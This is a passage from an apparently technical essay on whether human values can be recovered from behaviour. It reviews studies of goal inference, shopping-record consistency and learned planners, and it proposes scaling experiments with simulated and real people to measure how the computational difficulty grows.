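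Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending patterns between rounds 10,000 times and recomputed the index. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled records were more consistent than the real one, they counted the person as approximately maximising some value function. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test, but only 23% did in the supermarket. For most shoppers, the largest consistent set might therefore be partly an accident of the prices they faced. Repeated measurements can also disagree. Nitsch (2022) reports low reliability for measures of rationality in eight data sets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

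These findings matter for the recovery task because an observer may learn someone's typical mistakes in one setting and assume they make the same mistakes in another. If people make different mistakes in supermarkets than in experiments, the observer will misread them, and faster computation won't fix this.

### Inferring goals in small worlds

Researchers can use games to test whether a program infers goals correctly, because they know what the player is trying to do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that infers a player's goal from their moves, including bad moves. In one game, the player needs keys to reach a coloured gem. If a player who wants the blue gem wastes a key and can no longer reach it, the program can still infer that goal.

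The program models players as searching for a plan for a limited time, carrying out what they find and then planning again. It keeps ten guesses for each possible goal, each with its own partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only when the player has reached the end of it or done something unexpected. An older method works out in advance how a slightly erratic player would pursue every goal from a large sample of positions. The table compares how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a simulated player's moves.

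| Game | Possible goals | Possible positions | New method correct | Older method correct | New method's seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10^5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10^30 | 87% | 5% | 28 |

In the server game, the older method took over 1,000 seconds per move and did no better than guessing. The new method took only about seven times as long on that game as on the blocks, although the server game has about 10^25 times as many positions. So having many possible positions needn't make goals hard to infer.

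The number of possible goals is a more serious obstacle, because the program needs separate guesses for each one. Going from five goals to twenty is manageable, but the customer with a hundred possible concerns has 2^100 possible value functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that they considered only finite sets of goals, whereas the set of goals people pursue is easily infinite.

The simulated players in the table also planned either as the program assumed or perfectly. Five real people were a harder test, and the program identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% of the time with the blocks. Its guesses in the gem game had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a version of the older method that was given in advance the positions that would come up. The samples are small, and the results are old by the standards of AI research.

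In another experiment, the observer sees only one position and no moves. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and kept only those that passed through the observed position. On a grid of 49 squares, it needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead worked backwards from the observed position to where the player might have started, and forwards to where the player might be going. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera to avoid wasting time on rays that never reach it. Ten simulated journeys per goal were then enough for comparable results on the grid.

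A method's running time gives only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, because a faster method may exist. Someone who had timed only the earlier method might have concluded that the problem was hard.

Ten journeys were less adequate in bigger problems. The statistical distance between the answers from ten journeys and from 1,000 was about 0.03 on the simplest grid, but about 0.36 when the player was spelling words with blocks. Chandra and colleagues leave the question of how the number of journeys must grow with the size of the problem to future work, but they report that the time per sample is proportional to the number of possible goals.

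They also compared the program's answers with the judgements of 200 people and found strong correlations. This shows that the program's answers resemble people's judgements, but not that either are right about what players want.

People may stop considering every possible plan when a task becomes complicated. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 people in Japan part of the path of a character collecting coloured parts, and asked which object the character was trying to build. Their answers had an overall correlation of 0.77 with those of a program that considered every possible plan, and 0.92 with those of a program that favoured plans an observer could easily predict.

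The program that considered every plan matched people less well when the character had more types of part left to collect, with a correlation of −0.71 between its accuracy as a model of people and the number of types remaining. But there were only nine tasks, of which six had one type remaining, two had two and one had three. Nakahashi and Yamada had also designed the tasks so that the two programs would disagree. The result is suggestive evidence that people rely on a shortcut, and that in some cases it leads them to a goal that is less likely under the full calculation. If so, the speed at which people infer each other's goals is weaker evidence that the full problem is easy.

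### Good predictions and bad values

The clearest measured difference between predicting behaviour and recovering values comes from simulated people. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) generated mazes in which seven squares had positive or negative values, and simulated twelve kinds of people walking through the mazes. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were too confident or too cautious. Half of the twelve kinds also made random mistakes.

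Each learning method inferred the values of the squares. Shah and colleagues then planned the best route for the inferred values and measured how much of the maximum possible reward it would earn. This test is very close to the recovery task. They also tested whether the inferred values and planner could predict the same person's moves after the walls changed. The table shows the results for the people who planned perfectly.

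| How the method handles the planner | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learns it together with the values, starting from nothing | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learns it together with the values, starting from a rational planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learns it first, from people whose values it is told | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assumes an exact rational planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

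The method that predicted best was almost useless for recovering the values, earning only 2.6% of the reward, and the worst predictor recovered them best. The gap is partly an artefact, because several moves are often equally good and a method gets no credit for picking a different one from the person. But that doesn't explain the best predictor's low reward. Nothing in that method favoured the true values and planner over other pairs that fit the behaviour, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

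The last two rows help identify what went wrong in the other methods. The exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, so the behaviour must contain nearly all the information a helper needs. The neural networks worked from the same behaviour but earned about 10 percentage points less, so their losses came from imperfect learning, not missing information.

A wrong assumption can do far more damage. When the simulated people planned well but made random mistakes, the exact planner earned 8.7% of the reward because it treated every mistake as deliberate. The method that had first learned from people with known values earned 91.4%. Shah and colleagues used the neural networks of 2019, so these scores are also dated, but researchers using newer networks would still have to choose between assuming a planner and learning one.

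Prediction has improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. This is strong evidence that a fast method can learn much of what is predictable about people's choices in experiments.

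Critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, whereas people typically recall about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well if it sees the person's real earlier choices, but behaves differently from people when it has to continue from its own choices. Neither criticism undermines its success at the prediction task, in which the observer always sees the person's real earlier choices. But Centaur outputs choices, not values, so a high score on that task would not show that anyone could recover values from it.

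### Testing how the difficulty grows

To find out whether real people are easy cases, researchers would have to time the same methods on records of increasing length. They could start with existing data. The shoppers in the study by Chen and colleagues visited the supermarket on about 12 days a month, so two years of separate visits would give about 280 baskets per person instead of 24. Researchers could then time the methods on stretches of 35, 70, 140 and 280 visits by the same people. The visits in each stretch should be consecutive, because a random selection would break up habits and temporary changes in taste. Researchers should also distinguish more goods than meat and vegetables, since problems with two goods are easy anyway.

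An analysis of separate visits would also have to allow for what people already have at home. Someone who bought a month's supply of rice last week won't buy any this week, even at a lower price, and this can look like a contradiction.

Doubling the length of the record makes it easier to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. If a program takes 1 second on a typical record of 100 purchases and 8 seconds on one of 200, at least three formulas fit both times exactly.

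| Purchases | Polynomial, (n/100)³ | Exponential in √n | Exponential in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 200 | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 400 | 64 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 800 | 8.5 minutes | 2.7 hours | 24 days |

In the polynomial column, each doubling multiplies the time by 8. In the last column, the factor is 8 at first, then 64, then 4,096, because each doubling squares the previous factor. The test needs a wide range of sizes because ordinary differences between people would hide a small gap, such as the one at 120 purchases, where the polynomial formula gives 1.7 seconds and the exponential one gives 1.5.

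Computer scientists have used this approach on other hard problems. They fit several formulas to the running times for small instances, then test each formula's predictions on larger ones. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resample the measured times and refit the formulas. Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle found in 2014 that the time a leading program took to solve random travelling salesman problems grew roughly exponentially in the square root of the number of cities. They could not have found this by comparing only polynomials with ordinary exponentials.

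How fast running time grows with problem size can also depend on the method. In 2015 Zongxu Mu and Hoos timed several programs on random logical formulas close to the threshold where solutions disappear. On formulas that had solutions, the median time grew polynomially for programs that start with a guess and keep adjusting it, but exponentially for programs that search systematically. Only the systematic programs can prove that a formula has no solution. Tests of value inference should therefore include both kinds of program, and report separately how long it takes to find a good explanation and how long to prove that no better one exists.

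### The slowest records

Median times aren't enough, because they can hide a small share of very slow cases. Suppose the polynomial column of the table describes 98% of people and the last column describes the other 2%. With 800 purchases per person, the median time would be under nine minutes, but the slowest records would take 24 days. A study of 93 people would include only about two of these slow cases. A study with 1,000 people at each record size would include about 20 per size, enough for a rough estimate of how their times grow with the number of purchases.

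When a program doesn't finish, researchers should also keep the record and count it as taking longer than the time limit. Leaving out unfinished records makes the problem look easier than it is. In Choi and colleagues' study, the six people without an answer were more than 6% of the sample, but the median wouldn't have revealed them.

Levin's definition of easy on average limits how fast the running time may grow as the share of unfinished records shrinks. To test whether inference meets this definition, researchers could find the time limit at which a program finishes 90% of records, then 99%, then 99.9%. If inference is easy on average, some program's limit should rise by no more than a roughly steady factor each time the unfinished share falls tenfold, and that factor shouldn't keep growing as the records get longer. Measuring the 99.9% limit would take many thousands of records, which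 supermarkets have.

The next step would be to find out why some records are slow. Kevin Leyton-Brown, Hoos and others have developed empirical hardness models for satisfiability and similar problems. They measure many features of each instance that are quick to compute, such as the number of clauses per variable, fit a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of a program's running time, and test it on new instances. If the model predicts well, the features it uses suggest what makes an instance hard for that program.

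For shopping records, the features could include the number of goods, the number of contradictions and how the contradictions connect. The last may matter most. Suppose 4% of purchases are mistakes and every contradiction is between two purchases. A record of 400 purchases then has 16 mistakes, so it is feasible to try both ways to break each contradictory pair. A record of 4,000 has 160 mistakes, and the same search could involve up to 2^160 cases.

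But a program can deal separately with groups of purchases if no contradictions connect one group to another. If the 160 mistakes fall into 40 separate groups of four, there are at most 40 × 2^4, or 640, cases to check. It would therefore be useful to measure the largest connected group in real records of increasing length. If it stays small, this problem is easy to solve for those people. If it contains a fixed share of the mistakes however long the record gets, this shortcut fails, though another might work.

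### Simulated people with known values

Nobody can check whether a value function inferred from real shoppers is right. Simulated people solve this problem, as they did for Shah and colleagues. Researchers would choose the values and the planner, generate a record of behaviour and test whether a fast method can recover the values. They could then increase the number of concerns and the length of the record separately, to see which makes the values harder to recover.

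At small sizes, the fast method can be compared with exhaustive search, which gives the best possible answer. With 20 concerns, there are about a million value functions. With 40, there are about a trillion, and checking them all takes 18 minutes at a billion a second. With 50, it takes 13 days. If exhaustive search recovers the values and the fast method doesn't, the failure is computational. If exhaustive search also fails, even with the right planner and the right prior probabilities, the record contains too little information.

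At larger sizes, researchers can still learn something about why the fast method missed the true values by comparing them with its answer. For each of the two value functions, they multiply its prior probability by the probability it gives the record, as in Bayes' rule. If the result is 2^−600 for the true values and 2^−640 for the method's answer, the method has missed an answer that is 2^40 times more probable, which is a computational failure. If the method's answer instead scores 2^−590, it is more probable than the true values given the record, so even an exhaustive search for the most probable answer wouldn't return the true ones. The comparison takes only two quick calculations, so it works with any number of concerns.

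This test gives the method the correct planner. Researchers could repeat it with a slightly wrong planner to measure how much the wrong assumption worsens the results. Otherwise they might mistake a result like the exact planner's 8.7% for a failure of computation.

The values of simulated people could also be easier or harder to infer than those of real people, for example if the simulation accidentally leaves clues like those in the random set meals. One check is to train a program to distinguish simulated records from real ones. If it succeeds easily, results from the simulation may not apply to people. Using Centaur to generate realistic records wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows what values, if any, its choices express.

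Experimenters can also give real people known values for an hour. They could pay each participant according to a secret table of what each outcome is worth, and ask an observer to recover the table from the participant's choices. Those choices would come from human planning instead of a simulation. Experimenters could lengthen the table from five entries to fifty, although people might cope with a long table by ignoring most of it. These paid goals would still be simpler than what people want from their lives.

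### What the results could show

The table sets out four possible patterns, assuming that researchers test several good methods over a wide range of sizes.

| Result as the problems grow | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies both the median time and the time for the slowest 1% by a steady factor, and fast methods rarely miss better answers | Real people are easy cases |
| The factor is steady for the median but keeps rising for the slowest 1% | Most people are easy cases, but a minority are hard |
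| The factor keeps rising for the median with every method, or fast methods increasingly miss the true values although these score best | Real people are hard cases |
| The true values often stop scoring best | Neither side, because the records don't determine the values |

The second pattern would be reassuring for a service that recommends lunches, but not for a system whose optimisation makes hard cases more common. The third pattern would be more convincing if very different programs failed on the same records, and if those records stayed hard after small random changes to prices or purchases.

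None of these patterns would prove anything about polynomial time, which concerns how running time grows as the input grows without limit. Any finite list of times fits both a polynomial and an exponential formula. If a program's running time on n choices is proportional to 1.0001^n, 10,000 choices take less than three times as long as one, so the exponential growth is easy to miss. If the time is proportional to n^20, the program runs in polynomial time but looks hopeless, because doubling the number of choices multiplies the time by about a million.

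Evidence of hardness is also limited because experiments can test only existing methods. The software of 2007 failed on the records of the six people, but in 2014 each person's records took at most 3.3 seconds to process. One method needed 300,000 simulated journeys, and its successor needed ten. Proving hardness would require ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

A helper, though, only has to handle records of finite length. A person who makes 100 recorded choices a day for 80 years leaves a record of about three million choices. If the running time grew as 1.0001^n, where n is the number of choices, a test with 10,000 choices would probably miss the problem, but a program would need about 10^130 times as long for the full record as for a single choice. Tests on simulated records of three million choices would reveal the difficulty, though they couldn't settle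 what happens with longer records.
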